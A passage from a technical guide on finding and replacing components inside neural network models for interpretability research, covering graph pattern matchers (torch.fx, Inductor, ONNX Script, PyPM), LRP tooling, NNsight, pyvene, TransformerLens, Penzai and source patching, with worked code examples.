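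Each match includes a map from the pattern's nodes to the model's nodes. With PyTorch's *SubgraphMatcherWithNameNodeMap*, the pattern also returns a dictionary of names, so a researcher can label the relu output "hidden" in the pattern and then look up "hidden" in every match.

### When a match can be replaced

Replacing a component deletes its old nodes, so nothing else in the model can depend on them. PyTorch's matcher therefore requires that every value inside a match is used only within the match, except for the values the pattern returns.

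The MLP in the block meets this condition. The output of `%matmul` goes only to `%relu`, whose output goes only to `%matmul_1`. The addition outside the match uses the output of `%matmul_1`, which is allowed because the pattern returns that value. The addition also uses `%x`, which is harmless because `%x` is bound to a placeholder and will still exist after the replacement.

Now suppose the block uses the relu output a second time:

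```python
def forward(self, x):
    act = torch.relu(self.w1 @ x)
    return x + self.w2 @ act + act
```

For x = (1, 2), this returns (1, 2) + (1.5, 3) + (3, 0) = (5.5, 5). The operations still match the pattern, but the last addition uses (3, 0), which only the old MLP computes. The matcher therefore drops the match, and `replace_pattern` returns an empty list and leaves the model unchanged. It doesn't raise an error, so users should always check the number of matches. If the environment variable `PYTORCH_MATCHER_LOGLEVEL` is set to `INFO`, the matcher logs how many matches it dropped for this reason.

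The user can solve this by returning the shared value from the pattern:

```python
def mlp_and_hidden(x, w1, w2):
    act = torch.relu(w1 @ x)
    return w2 @ act, act
```

The replacement must then also return two values, so the researcher has to decide what the second consumer receives. The block returns (4, 2) if they zero the MLP's output but keep the hidden activation, and (1, 2) if they zero both. These are different experiments, and the graph doesn't determine which one counts as "ablating the MLP".

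Real models often have extra consumers like this. A model captured with its key-value cache returns the keys and values of every layer, so an attention pattern that treats them as internal will match nothing. The same happens if the model returns its attention weights.

The matcher also rejects a match if replacing it as a unit would create a cycle. Suppose we run two copies of the block in a row and want one function to replace both residual additions:

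```python
def two_additions(a, b, m):
    s = a + b
    return s, s + m
```

With x = (1, 2), the first addition gives (2.5, 5). The second MLP turns that into (3.75, 7.5), and the second addition gives (6.25, 12.5). The replacement function would need (3.75, 7.5) as an input, but the second MLP can't compute it until the function has returned (2.5, 5). Since the function and the second MLP would each have to run before the other, the matcher drops the match.

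This can happen only if the pattern returns more than one value. If it returns only one, every path out of the match goes through that output, and a path leading back in would mean that the original graph already had a cycle. A researcher who replaces whole MLPs or attention layers that each have one output only has to check for extra consumers.

### A formal definition of a match

Cutler, Collins and colleagues developed PyPM, a pattern language for a compiler at NVIDIA. Their matcher had grown to thousands of lines of C++ without a specification, so they had no definition of correctness for the code. *Pattern Matching in AI Compilers and its Formalization (Extended)* (2025) provides one.

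They represent a computation as a term, which is an operator applied to other terms. Our block is the term

Add(x, MatMul(W2, Relu(MatMul(W1, x))))

where x, W1 and W2 are constants. A pattern is a variable, an operator applied to other patterns, or a choice between two patterns, written p ∥ p′. A substitution θ assigns terms to variables. The statement "term t matches pattern p under θ" then follows from three rules:

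- A variable v matches t if θ assigns t to v.
- f(p₁, …, pₙ) matches f(t₁, …, tₙ) if every pᵢ matches tᵢ under the same θ.
- p ∥ p′ matches t if either p or p′ matches t.

For example, MatMul(b, Relu(MatMul(a, v))) matches the MLP inside our block when θ assigns W1 to a, W2 to b and x to v. PyTorch's matcher found these same bindings.

Cutler and colleagues also write the backtracking search as a small abstract machine and verify that it is sound using the proof checker Coq. If the machine succeeds, its θ satisfies the rules, and if it stops with a failure, no θ does. The proof covers this idealised machine, not the C++ code. The machine doesn't find every valid θ. For example, the pattern f(v, w) ∥ f(w, v) matches f(c₁, c₂) in two ways, but the machine always returns the first because it tries alternatives in order. When two inputs have interchangeable roles in a pattern, the order of the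 alternatives determines which input gets which role.

The definition doesn't cover extra consumers. Cutler and colleagues model the graph as a tree, so a value with two consumers appears twice. A match under this definition means that the operations fit the pattern, but a tool still has to check that removing them is safe.

### Matchers in compilers and optimisers

Other tools use the same basic search but differ in how they write patterns and how much variation they accept.

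| Matcher | What it searches | How it allows for variation |
|---|---|---|
| torch.fx | FX graphs | Placeholders match anything; users can choose to ignore constants |
| Inductor | FX graphs inside PyTorch's compiler | Ignores sizes and other constants at first, then checks again with the real sizes |
| ONNX Script | Models in the ONNX format | Alternative patterns; constants can differ within a tolerance |
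| PyPM | Graphs inside NVIDIA's compiler | Alternative patterns, patterns that refer to themselves, variables that stand for any operator |
| KFAC-JAX | jaxprs | A list of patterns, which users can extend |

PyTorch's *Inductor Pattern Matcher* explains that users of Inductor, the default backend of torch.compile, supply a search function, a replacement function and example inputs. Tracing the search function with example inputs often puts their sizes into the pattern as constants, so the first comparison ignores numbers. When Inductor finds a match, it traces the search function again with the sizes of the model's tensors and repeats the comparison. Users can add their own final check.

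Inductor's matcher also accounts for operations that overwrite tensors. It numbers the stretches of code between these operations and discards any match that spans more than one stretch, because a value may have changed between the matched operations. The torch.fx matcher has no such check. But PyTorch's developers promise to keep `replace_pattern` backwards compatible, while Inductor's matcher is in a private module that may change between releases.

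The two matchers can also edit different parts of the same model. In `x + a + b + c`, a pattern of two additions matches the first pair and the last pair, which overlap. torch.fx replaces the first pair, but Inductor searches from the end of the graph and replaces the last.

ONNX is a format for moving models between frameworks, and ONNX Script is a Microsoft library for writing and rewriting ONNX models. Microsoft's *Source code for onnxscript.rewriter._matcher* includes the same test for extra consumers, but the caller can turn it off. Turning it off is useful for interpretability because a researcher who only wants to read a component's values, or edit its output while keeping the original nodes, doesn't need to delete any nodes.

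When a pattern has several output nodes, ONNX Script tries every combination of nodes with the right operations. Suppose the outputs are the query, key and value projections, and the model has 32 layers with seven weight multiplications each. Each output then has 224 candidates, which makes about 11 million combinations. Inductor avoids most of this work by looking for the remaining outputs among the consumers of nodes it has already matched.

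**KFAC-JAX and Oryx.** K-FAC is a training algorithm that needs to know which parameters belong to the same layer and what type of layer it is. KFAC-JAX, an implementation for JAX, finds this out by tracing the user's function and searching the result. An example function for a dense layer, adapted from the one in its guide, looks like this:

```python
def dense_layer(inputs, params):
    result = jnp.matmul(inputs, params[0])
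    if len(params) == 2:
        result = result + params[1]
    return result
```

The user puts this function into a `GraphPattern`, along with example arguments for tracing it and a function that reads settings from the traced operations. The guide's example arguments include a bias, so the pattern contains an addition. Without the bias, the same function would produce a different pattern.

KFAC-JAX's next step is close to an intervention. It builds a new function that has an extra input for each layer, set to zero, and adds this input to the layer's output. It does this because K-FAC needs gradients with respect to each layer's output, and JAX can't differentiate with respect to a value inside a function.

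If we do this by hand for the first multiplication in our block, we get

y = x + W2·relu(W1·x + d)

With d = (0, 0), the output is still (2.5, 5), and the gradient of its second coordinate with respect to d is (1, 0). With d = (0, 2), relu receives (3, 1) and the output becomes (2.5, 6), as in the activation patching example. An interpretability researcher could use the same construction with non-zero inputs to edit every matched layer of a JAX model.

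Oryx, another JAX library, has a more general rewriting system in its experimental module `oryx.experimental.matching`. TensorFlow's *Module* page for the module lists a basic pattern matcher, tools for writing rewrite rules, and utilities for applying those rules to JAX functions.

**Rewriting until nothing matches.** PyPM's compiler applies its rules until no pattern matches. The rewriter in Apache TVM, an open-source compiler, also runs repeatedly, and *Pattern Matching in Relay* warns that the rewriter will loop if its output matches the pattern again. Compiler rules can usually avoid this because they replace several operations with one different operation. But a replacement function that calls the original component, such as one that doubles the MLP's output, puts the pattern back into the graph each time. TVM's `rewrite_once=True` option prevents the loop.

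### Components that the search misses

A pattern written for one version of a component can miss the others. For example, many transformers use GELU as the non-linear function in their MLPs:

GELU(x) = x/2 · (1 + erf(x/√2))

where erf is a standard function from statistics. Cutler and colleagues found that some models in Hugging Face's library compute the first factor as x divided by 2 and others as x times 0.5. PyPM handles this with two alternatives for "half of x", which the GELU pattern can use as a unit. Without alternatives, a component with ten such choices could need 1,024 patterns. GPT-2 uses an approximation of GELU based on tanh, which is a different function and needs its own pattern.

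In torch.fx, `torch.relu(x)`, `F.relu(x)`, `x.relu()` and an `nn.ReLU` module compute the same function but produce different nodes, so a pattern with one of them won't match the others. The matcher also compares arguments by position, so `x + out` doesn't match `out + x`. A normalisation pattern with the constant 1e-6 won't match a layer that uses 1e-5 unless the user sets the matcher to ignore constants.

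Modules that torch.fx keeps as single nodes cause a bigger problem. The matcher identifies such a node by its path in the model, such as `layers.0.fc1`. A pattern containing this node can't match `layers.5.fc1`, even though the two layers perform the same operation. PyTorch's linear layers are single nodes by default, so this affects most transformers written in PyTorch.

Capturing the model with torch.export avoids the problem by turning all modules into ATen operators, but the pattern must then use ATen operators too. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.fx.subgraph_rewriter* shows that if the user passes an ordinary function, `replace_pattern` traces it with torch.fx. The trace records `torch.relu` instead of `torch.ops.aten.relu.default`. The user can write the pattern with ATen calls or pass a graph captured the same way as the model. Inductor does this automatically by tracing its patterns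 with the same rules it uses to break up the model's operators.

Some models compute queries, keys and values with three separate multiplications, while others multiply once by a larger matrix and split the result. No single sequence of operations matches both versions, so the researcher needs two patterns. In the second version, queries, keys and values come from the same split and differ only in their index (0, 1 or 2). If the matcher ignored all constants, including these indices, a pattern written only for the queries would match all three. Inductor still compares indices when it ignores other constants, for this kind of reason.

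A compiler may rearrange operations before the search. Cutler and colleagues give the example of a rule that replaces AᵀBᵀ, the product of two transposed matrices, with (BA)ᵀ. The result is the same, but a pattern with two transposes no longer matches.

Compilers also use pattern matching to find attention and replace it with a fused kernel. PyPM has a rule that finds softmax(αQKᵀ)V, where Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values and α is a constant, and replaces the whole expression with one operation. A search for the softmax then finds nothing, so researchers should search the graph before the compiler optimises it. If the model's own code calls a fused kernel, the graph has no separate softmax even before optimisation.

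### Matches in the wrong place

A pattern can also match code other than the intended component. Because placeholders match anything, the pattern `w2 @ torch.relu(w1 @ x)` doesn't require w1 and w2 to be weights. For example, an attention layer that uses relu in place of softmax multiplies the keys by a query, applies relu, and multiplies the values by the result. These are the same operations as in our MLP, so the pattern matches them, with the keys as w1 and the values as w2.

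A filter can exclude such matches:

```python
def uses_weights(match, model_graph, pattern_graph):
    x, w1, w2 = match.placeholder_nodes
    return w1.op == "get_attr" and w2.op == "get_attr"

subgraph_rewriter.replace_pattern_with_filters(
    gm, mlp, mlp_without_relu, match_filters=[uses_weights])
```

The filter accepts the MLP, whose weights come from `get_attr` nodes, and rejects the attention layer. It would need a different test for a graph from torch.export, where weights are inputs. TVM lets users put a condition like this in the pattern itself by requiring an input to be constant.

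Short patterns are the most likely to match unintended parts of the graph. A pattern for a normalisation layer will match the normalisation before attention, before the MLP and at the end of the model, plus any applied to queries and keys. Comparing the number of matches with the number of layers catches many mistakes, but the count can still be correct if the search misses one real component and finds one false one. Looking up the source line for a few of the matched nodes also catches many mistakes.

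### Replacing operations for relevance propagation

Among interpretability tools, LXT comes closest to this technique. It computes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that starts with one of the model's output scores and divides it among the inputs by working backwards through the network. LXT does this with PyTorch's backward pass, which normally computes gradients, by giving operations a different backward rule. For a linear layer z = Wx + b, the rule is

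R_in = x ⊙ Wᵀ·(R_out / (z + ε))

where R_out is the relevance of the layer's output, R_in is the relevance of its input, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

Our block shows why LXT has to replace operations. The second coordinate of y is 5, of which 2 comes from x and 3 from the MLP. An ordinary gradient passes through an addition unchanged to both inputs, so a relevance of 5 would become 5 for x and another 5 for the MLP. The LRP rule divides it in proportion, giving 2 to x and 3 to the MLP. Going back through the MLP, the 3 splits into 1 for the first coordinate of x and 2 for the second. The total relevance of x is (1, 4), which adds up to 5, as it should.

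Every addition of two tensors in the model's code therefore needs a replacement, including each residual addition. For the library's early demonstrations, LXT's developers edited Hugging Face's source code by hand. But LXT can also replace operations in a traced graph, as LXT's *On-the-fly Modifications* explains:

```python
import torch.nn.functional as F
import lxt.functional as lf

new_rules = {
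    operator.add: lf.add2,
    F.softmax: lf.softmax,
    nn.Linear: lxt.rules.EpsilonRule,
}
traced = Composite(new_rules).register(model, dummy_inputs={"x": x})
```

When the user supplies dummy inputs, LXT traces the model with torch.fx and replaces each listed operation with its own function. The new functions return the same values as the old ones in the forward pass and differ only in the backward pass.

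LXT replaces traced operations, but it doesn't search for patterns of several operations. Each entry in its dictionary is one operation or one type of module. This is enough for LRP, which needs a rule for every addition regardless of which component contains it. Hook-based tools are more limited. Zennit, the LRP library that inspired much of LXT's code, requires models to use modules even for activation functions, and a plain `+` isn't a module.

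Tracing doesn't work with gradient checkpointing (which saves memory by recomputing activations), some models can't be traced at all, and LXT can't undo the replacement afterwards. LXT now recommends a different method for most users. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows how to get the same relevance values by modifying an ordinary gradient calculation and multiplying the result by the input. LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers* describes this version as significantly faster and easier to use. The new version patches the model's class while the program is running and doesn't need a traced graph.

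Attaching a rule to each operation also makes the result depend on how the model's code is written. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that the rules for products in AttnLRP, the version of LRP that LXT implements, can give different results for two implementations of the same function. For example, suppose a·b·c has a relevance of 12 and the rule divides relevance equally between the two factors of each multiplication. If the code computes (a·b)·c, then a gets 3, b gets 3 and c gets 6. If it computes a·(b·c), then a gets 6 and the others get 3 each.

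## Finding components by module name, model tree or source code

A researcher who wants to edit a whole MLP or attention layer can look it up by its name in the model's code. Experiments often don't need the extra work of a pattern search, which identifies a component by its operations and the way data flows between them. Other tools work on models written as editable trees, or change the source code before the model runs.

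### Module names

PyTorch arranges a model's modules in a tree and gives each one a path. In Hugging Face's version of GPT-2, the MLP of the sixth layer is `transformer.h[5].mlp`, and the non-linear function inside it is `transformer.h[5].mlp.act`. A researcher can use these paths to attach a hook to a module or replace it with another.

NNsight, a library for reading and editing activations, uses the same paths. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, edit one MLP of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, roughly like this:

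```python
down = lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
with lm.trace("The truth is the"):
    down.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    out = lm.output.save()
```

The module `down_proj` is the MLP's last matrix multiplication, so its input is the MLP's hidden vector. The code sets three entries of that vector to 10 at the last token, and Llama then completes the sentence with a word of the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth". With an ordinary hook, the same edit takes six lines instead of three, because the user has to define, register and remove a callback.

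Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, present a library that takes a layer number and a component name instead of a path:

```python
config = pv.IntervenableConfig({
    "layer": 5,
    "component": "mlp_output",
    "intervention_type": pv.ZeroIntervention})
```

Other component names include `block_input`, `block_output` and `mlp_activation`. The user can also limit an edit to certain tokens or to certain entries of the vector. Because the description is a dictionary, researchers can save it to a file and share it with the model. pyvene attaches ordinary hooks to carry out the edit.

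pyvene also counts the calls to each hooked module. In a recurrent network, which applies the same module at every step of its input, the user can therefore change a single step.

Names differ between model families, which is the bigger nuisance. Hugging Face's library has separate code and naming conventions for each family. The table compares the names in GPT-2 and Llama, and its last column gives the names that TransformerLens, an interpretability library, uses for both. The mappings come from TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification*.

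| Component | GPT-2 | Llama | TransformerLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of layers | `transformer.h` | `model.layers` | `blocks` |
| Attention | `attn` | `self_attn` | `attn` |
| Queries, keys and values | `c_attn` | `q_proj`, `k_proj`, `v_proj` | `q`, `k`, `v` |
| Matrices at the start of the MLP | `c_fc` | `gate_proj`, `up_proj` | `in`, plus `gate` for Llama |
| Matrix at the end of the MLP | `c_proj` | `down_proj` | `out` |
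| Final normalisation | `transformer.ln_f` | `model.norm` | `ln_final` |

Some of these differences are in the models' structure, not just their module names. GPT-2 computes queries, keys and values with a single matrix, and Llama's MLP has one more matrix than GPT-2's.

A name can also stay the same while the value behind it changes. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that since version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library, the layers of Llama and Qwen return a tensor instead of a tuple with the tensor inside, and that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. It is easy to see how. Suppose an experiment sets the residual stream to zero at the last token:

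```python
layer.output[0][:, -1] = 0
```

If `output` is a tuple, `output[0]` is a tensor indexed by prompt, position and vector entry, and the line zeroes the whole vector at the last position of every prompt. If `output` is a bare tensor, `output[0]` is the first prompt alone, and the line still runs without an error but zeroes the last entry of the vector at every position in that prompt.

### Operations without a module

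Module paths can't reach operations that have no module. In *Accessing operations in `forward()`*, a PyTorch forum thread, a user wants the output of `torch.flatten`, which the model's forward function calls directly. The suggested fixes are to rewrite the forward function or return the extra value from it, but this user couldn't do either.

graphpatch handles this case with node paths from a captured graph. NNsight has an attribute called `.source`, which traces into a module's forward function and exposes the operations there. Users can print `module.source` to see what is available.

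Dumas uses this feature in nnterp, a small library built on NNsight, to read and set attention weights. Users turn on access to the weights with `enable_attention_probs=True` and find those for layer 5 at `model.attention_probabilities[5]`. This requires Hugging Face's slower "eager" attention, because fused kernels don't expose the weights. It also depends on details of the forward function's code, and Dumas warns that a new release of Hugging Face's library can break it by renaming a variable. When he wrote the paper, access to the weights was still unfinished for four model classes, including the one for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

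### Standard names

Researchers often want to run one experiment on several models. TransformerLens originally made this possible by re-implementing the models in a single class, `HookedTransformer`, which loads their weights and has hook points at fixed places. The residual stream entering the first layer is always `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, and that layer's attention weights are always `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern`.

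The drawback, according to the TransformerLens migration guide, is that someone has to rewrite the forward pass of every new architecture, and any difference from Hugging Face's version may be a bug. A researcher could then spend weeks explaining a behaviour of the copy that the original doesn't have. Johnson (2024) adds in *Penzai + Treescope* that the re-implementation didn't support efficient text generation or running on several devices.

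`HookedTransformer` also changes the weights by default. For example, it multiplies the gain of each normalisation layer into the matrix that follows. Suppose the gain is (2, 1) and the next matrix is W1 = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] from our block. RMSNorm turns the vector (1, 2) into (0.63, 1.26) before the gain. In the original model, the gain turns this into (1.26, 1.26), and W1 turns that into (2.53, 0). After the change, the matrix is [[2, 1], [2, −1]], and it turns (0.63, 1.26) into (2.53, 0). The result is the same, but the matrix receives a different input, so an input saved from one version is wrong if a researcher patches it into the other.

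Version 3 of TransformerLens replaces the re-implementation with `TransformerBridge`, which runs Hugging Face's own code. An adapter for each architecture maps its modules to standard names, and TransformerLens puts a `hook_in` and a `hook_out` around each mapped module. Old hook names still work as aliases. The weights stay unchanged unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, so a notebook moved from version 2 without that call can get different activations under the same name.

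Writing an adapter is much less work than rewriting a model, and TransformerLens now loads more than 9,000 models from over 50 architecture families. Someone still has to write an adapter for each new family. TransformerLens' maintainer described a planned tool in the version 3.0 announcement that would have Claude, Anthropic's language model, draft these adapters.

Standard names can be ambiguous too. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` twice, once as the output of attention and once as the residual stream after attention. The two differ because the residual stream also includes the layer's input. A researcher can check which one the hook returns by subtracting one value from the other on a real prompt.

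nnterp standardises less. It renames Hugging Face's modules, so that GPT-2's `transformer.h` becomes `layers` and its `attn` becomes `self_attn`, and leaves the original names available. It also provides accessors such as `model.layers_output[5]`, which always give a tensor whether the layer returns a tensor or a tuple. Dumas tested it on more than 50 models.

Every time nnterp loads a model, it runs a short set of tests:

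- The outputs of the modules have the expected shapes.
- The attention weights sum to 1, if the user has enabled them.
- An intervention changes the model's output.
- Skipping layers doesn't let later tokens affect earlier ones.

According to Dumas, these tests caught the change in version 4.54 on the day of its release. He describes them as sanity checks, not guarantees. A wrong hook that returns plausible numbers could still pass. But the tests take almost no effort and are worth copying for anyone who writes hooks by hand.

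### Penzai's model trees

In a PyTorch model, the tree of modules shows which layers exist, but the forward functions determine how data moves between them. Penzai, a JAX library from Google DeepMind, puts that information in the tree as well. Layers such as `Sequential`, `Residual` and `Attention` only route values between the layers inside them, and small layers such as `Linear` and `Softmax` do the arithmetic. In outline, our block would look like this:

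```
Residual(
  Sequential(
    Linear(W1),
    Elementwise(relu),
    Linear(W2)))
```

The final addition has no node of its own because `Residual` runs whatever is inside it and adds the input to the result. Penzai models also have no settings or branches that change what a layer does at run time, so the printed tree completely describes the forward pass, and researchers change the computation by editing the tree.

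Penzai has selectors for this, which find parts of the tree by type or position. Penzai's *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024), a tutorial on one of Google's open models, inserts a layer that displays the attention weights. With a separate line for each stage, the edit looks like this:

```python
all_attention = pz.select(model).at_instances_of(pz.nn.Attention)
second_block = all_attention.pick_nth_selected(1)
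softmax = second_block.at_instances_of(pz.nn.Softmax)
patched = softmax.insert_after(DisplayIntermediateValue())
```

1. `pz.select(model)` starts with the whole model.
2. `at_instances_of(pz.nn.Attention)` selects every attention layer in it.
3. `pick_nth_selected(1)` keeps the one in the second block, since Penzai counts from zero.
4. `at_instances_of(pz.nn.Softmax)` looks inside that layer and selects its softmax.
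5. `insert_after` returns a copy of the model with the new layer after the softmax.

When `patched` runs, the new layer receives the attention weights of all 16 heads, displays them and returns them unchanged. A layer that returned something else would be an intervention. The original model works as before and shares its parameters in memory with `patched`.

`insert_after` is unsuitable for saving the weights from every layer because it would give each layer a copy of the same storage variable. The tutorial instead uses `apply_and_inline` with a function that creates a new variable for each layer.

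Johnson notes that editing the tree allows some changes that are awkward with hooks, such as replacing a component with a linear approximation of itself. There are also no hooks that a user might forget to remove. But a selector can't reach inside a primitive layer, and the model has to exist in Penzai's format. Johnson's paper lists Gemma, Llama, Mistral 7B and the Pythia models. Every other architecture needs a new implementation, which carries the same risk of small errors as in the older TransformerLens.

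### Patching the source code

Kramár's team at Google DeepMind wanted to reach any value in a model's forward function, including local variables, without persuading the code's maintainers to add tags. Editing a separate copy of the code would have meant updating that copy as developers kept changing the original, and a separate branch in the same repository would have needed about as much upkeep.

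*Mishax*, a library that Google DeepMind released in July 2024, stores only the edits to the source code. Each edit is a pair of code fragments, the original and its replacement. A module called `ast_patcher` replaces the original with the new fragment at run time.

The name refers to the abstract syntax tree, which Python builds when it parses a program. The tree contains the program's statements and expressions but not its spacing or comments, so changes to those don't affect the search. The following short version of the method uses only Python's standard library. It replaces relu with the identity in the `Block` class that we traced earlier:

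```python
import ast, inspect

class Patch(ast.NodeTransformer):
    def __init__(self, old, new):
        self.old = ast.dump(ast.parse(old).body[0])
        self.new = ast.parse(new).body[0]
        self.count = 0

    def visit(self, node):
        if ast.dump(node) == self.old:
            self.count += 1
            return self.new
        return self.generic_visit(node)

patch = Patch("act = torch.relu(pre)", "act = pre")
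tree = patch.visit(ast.parse(inspect.getsource(Block)))
assert patch.count == 1
exec(compile(tree, "patched", "exec"))
print(Block()(torch.tensor([1., 2.])))  # (2.5, 4)
```

`Patch` turns the old statement into a tree and compares it with every node in the tree of `Block`. When it finds an identical node, it substitutes the new statement. Python then compiles the edited tree and defines the class again. The new statement could also be `act = my_function(pre)`, which would let the researcher run any code at that point.

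If the model's developers change code elsewhere in the class, the patched version includes their changes automatically. If they rename `pre`, the fragment no longer matches, the assertion fails, and the researcher has to update one line. Without the count check, the program would run the unpatched model and the intervention would appear to have no effect. The method can still fail without an error if the line stays the same but an earlier line gives `pre` a different meaning.

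In this example, blocks created before the patch keep the old class, and another file that had already imported `Block` by name would still have the old one. The DeepMind team's tool can apply patches temporarily, for interactive work, or when Python first imports the code. Patching at import is more reliable because other files then pick up the patched version.

Source patching works on anything written in Python, whether or not it is a module. It can't change the inside of a compiled GPU routine, but it can replace the call to one.

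### Replacing the activation function in layer 5

Suppose we want to replace GELU in layer 5 of GPT-2, counting from zero, with a function `f`. In Hugging Face's code, GELU happens to be a module, so plain PyTorch is enough:

```python
class Replacement(torch.nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return f(x)

model.transformer.h[5].mlp.act = Replacement()
```

GELU does not run in that layer until the user puts the old module back. In Llama, the path would be `model.layers[5].mlp.act_fn`, preceded by the name of the variable that holds the model.

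With NNsight, the change applies to a single run:

```python
with model.trace(prompt):
    act = model.transformer.h[5].mlp.act
    act.output = f(act.input)
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

GELU still runs here, and `f`'s result replaces its output. nnterp has no standard name for values inside the MLP, so its users would write `model.layers[5].mlp.act`, where `layers[5].mlp` is nnterp's standard name and `act` is specific to GPT-2.

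In pyvene, an intervention on the component `mlp_activation` receives the values after GELU. Most choices of `f` can't be computed from these values, because GELU can map different inputs to the same output. For example, −0.5 and −1.05 both become about −0.154. Pyvene works well for scaling or zeroing the activations, but replacing the function that computes them is easier with the plain PyTorch assignment.

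TransformerLens has hooks on both sides of GELU, so one callback can save the input and another can overwrite the output:

```python
saved = {}

def keep(value, hook):
    saved["pre"] = value

def swap(value, hook):
    return f(saved["pre"])

bridge.run_with_hooks(tokens, fwd_hooks=[
    ("blocks.5.mlp.in.hook_out", keep),
    ("blocks.5.mlp.out.hook_in", swap)])
```

The same code runs on Llama without an error but does a different experiment. Llama's MLP computes

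W_down·(SiLU(W_gate·x) ⊙ W_up·x)

where SiLU is its activation function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The standard name `in` refers to W_up, whose output never goes through SiLU. The code above would feed `f(W_up·x)` to the last matrix and drop the gate entirely. The shapes agree, so nothing warns the user. The correct version also saves `blocks.5.mlp.gate.hook_out` and returns `f(gate) * up`.

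Penzai doesn't have this problem, because the activation function has its own place in the tree. For a model that Penzai supports, such as Pythia, the edit is:

```python
patched = (
    pz.select(model)
    .at_instances_of(TransformerFeedForward)
    .pick_nth_selected(5)
    .at_instances_of(pz.nn.Elementwise)
    .apply(lambda old: pz.nn.Elementwise(f))
)
```

`TransformerFeedForward` is Penzai's class for MLPs, and `Elementwise` is its layer for functions that treat each entry separately.

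Source patching is the least convenient method for this task. The line to replace in GPT-2's MLP class is `hidden_states = self.act(hidden_states)`, but all 12 layers use that class, so changing the line changes every layer. The new line could call a helper that checks which MLP it is in:

```python
# new line: hidden_states = activation(self, hidden_states)

def activation(mlp, x):
    if mlp is model.transformer.h[5].mlp:
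        return f(x)
    return mlp.act(x)
```

A graph search would find one GELU in each layer, and the researcher would replace the sixth match. For GPT-2, this is far more work than assigning a module. Graph search makes more sense for a model whose forward function calls GELU directly, or for a set of models whose modules have different names but perform the same operations. Whichever method a researcher chooses, making the same edit a second way on one prompt and comparing the logits is a useful check. On Llama, it would reveal the mistake with `in`.

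## Replacing a component with a user function

After finding a component, a researcher needs a function that fits in its place and a way to make the model run it. Assigning a new module or calling `replace_pattern` is enough for simple cases. Other experiments need a function that reads values from several parts of the model or changes every layer during the same run.

### What the function has to return

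The operations after a component only work correctly if its replacement returns the same kind of value. In our block, a function that replaces the MLP receives a vector of two numbers and has to return a vector of two numbers.

A wrong shape doesn't always cause an error, because PyTorch and JAX stretch a small tensor to fit when adding it to a larger one (broadcasting). If the function returns 3 instead of (1.5, 3), the block adds 3 to both entries of x and returns (4, 5). NNsight's `scan` mode reports the shape of any module's output without running the full model, so it's an easy way to check the original's shape.

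The number type and the device also have to match. Many large models store their weights in a 16-bit format, while PyTorch creates 32-bit tensors by default. Adding a 32-bit MLP output to a 16-bit residual stream works, but it turns the stream into 32-bit numbers, and the program then fails at a later multiplication by 16-bit weights. This wrapper prevents both problems:

```python
def replacement(x):
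    out = my_mlp(x)
    assert out.shape == x.shape
    return out.to(x)
```

`out.to(x)` converts the result to `x`'s number type and moves it to `x`'s device. The assertion works here because an MLP's input and output have the same shape.

Some experiments also need gradients. If the function converts its input to NumPy and back, or calls `detach()`, no gradient flows through it. Returning a constant also blocks the gradient, even when the output stays the same. For x = (1, 2), the gradient of the block's second output with respect to x is (1, 2). If we replace the MLP's output with the constant (1.5, 3), the block still returns (2.5, 5), but the gradient becomes (0, 1) because only the residual path still depends on x.

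Overwriting a tensor in place can also break the backward pass. For example, PyTorch saves the output of `relu` to calculate gradients and raises an error if the user has changed it. Editing a copy made with `clone()` avoids this.

### Editing the output or replacing the computation

A user's function can either change the component's output or compute a new output from the component's input. The component's original code has to run only if the function changes its output.

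An FX graph can do either. This code doubles the MLP's output:

```python
def double(x, out):
    return 2 * out

gm = symbolic_trace(Block())
node = {n.name: n for n in gm.graph.nodes}
old = node["matmul_1"]

with gm.graph.inserting_after(old):
    new = gm.graph.call_function(double, (node["x"], old))
old.replace_all_uses_with(new, delete_user_cb=lambda user: user is not new)
gm.recompile()
print(gm(torch.tensor([1., 2.])))  # (4, 8)
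```

The new node calls `double` with the block's input and the old MLP output. `replace_all_uses_with` then redirects the addition to the new node. Without the `delete_user_cb` condition, it would also replace the old MLP output in the new node's inputs, and the node would depend on itself.

To replace the whole MLP, we would pass only `node["x"]` to a function that computes the MLP's output itself. Nothing would then use the old nodes, so `gm.graph.eliminate_dead_code()` would delete them. In both cases, torch.fx calls the function without tracing it, so the function can contain branches, print statements or a call to another model. `replace_pattern` is stricter because it traces the replacement.

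| Method | Does the original component run? |
|---|---|
| Assigning a new module | No |
| `replace_pattern` | No |
| New FX node that takes the old output | Yes |
| Hook that overwrites a module's output | Yes |
| Assigning to `module.output` in NNsight | Yes |
| Planting a value with Oryx Harvest | Yes, unless the compiler removes the unused code |

If the original component still runs, it takes time and any side effects still happen. For example, an attention layer with a key-value cache stores its keys and values even if a hook then sets its output to zero. But the user's function can then use the original output, which it needs if it is to double that output or change one entry.

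All of these methods change the value for every operation that uses it. Changing it for only one operation requires editing a single connection in the graph.

### Tagged values in Oryx Harvest

Harvest is a module of Oryx, the JAX library mentioned earlier. The model's author marks a value with `sow`, which normally returns it unchanged. We can mark the relu output in our block:

```python
def block(x):
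    hidden = sow(jnp.maximum(w1 @ x, 0.), tag="acts", name="hidden")
    return x + w2 @ hidden

x = jnp.array([1., 2.])
reap(block, tag="acts")(x)
# {"hidden": (3, 0)}

plant(block, tag="acts")({"hidden": jnp.array([3., 1.])}, x)
# (2.5, 6)
```

`reap` collects the tagged values, and `plant` runs the function with other values in their place. The second call gives the same result as activation patching from x' = (2, 1). According to TensorFlow's reference for the module, `reap` and `plant` both wrap `harvest`, which takes a dictionary of values to plant and returns the function's output and every tagged value the user didn't plant.

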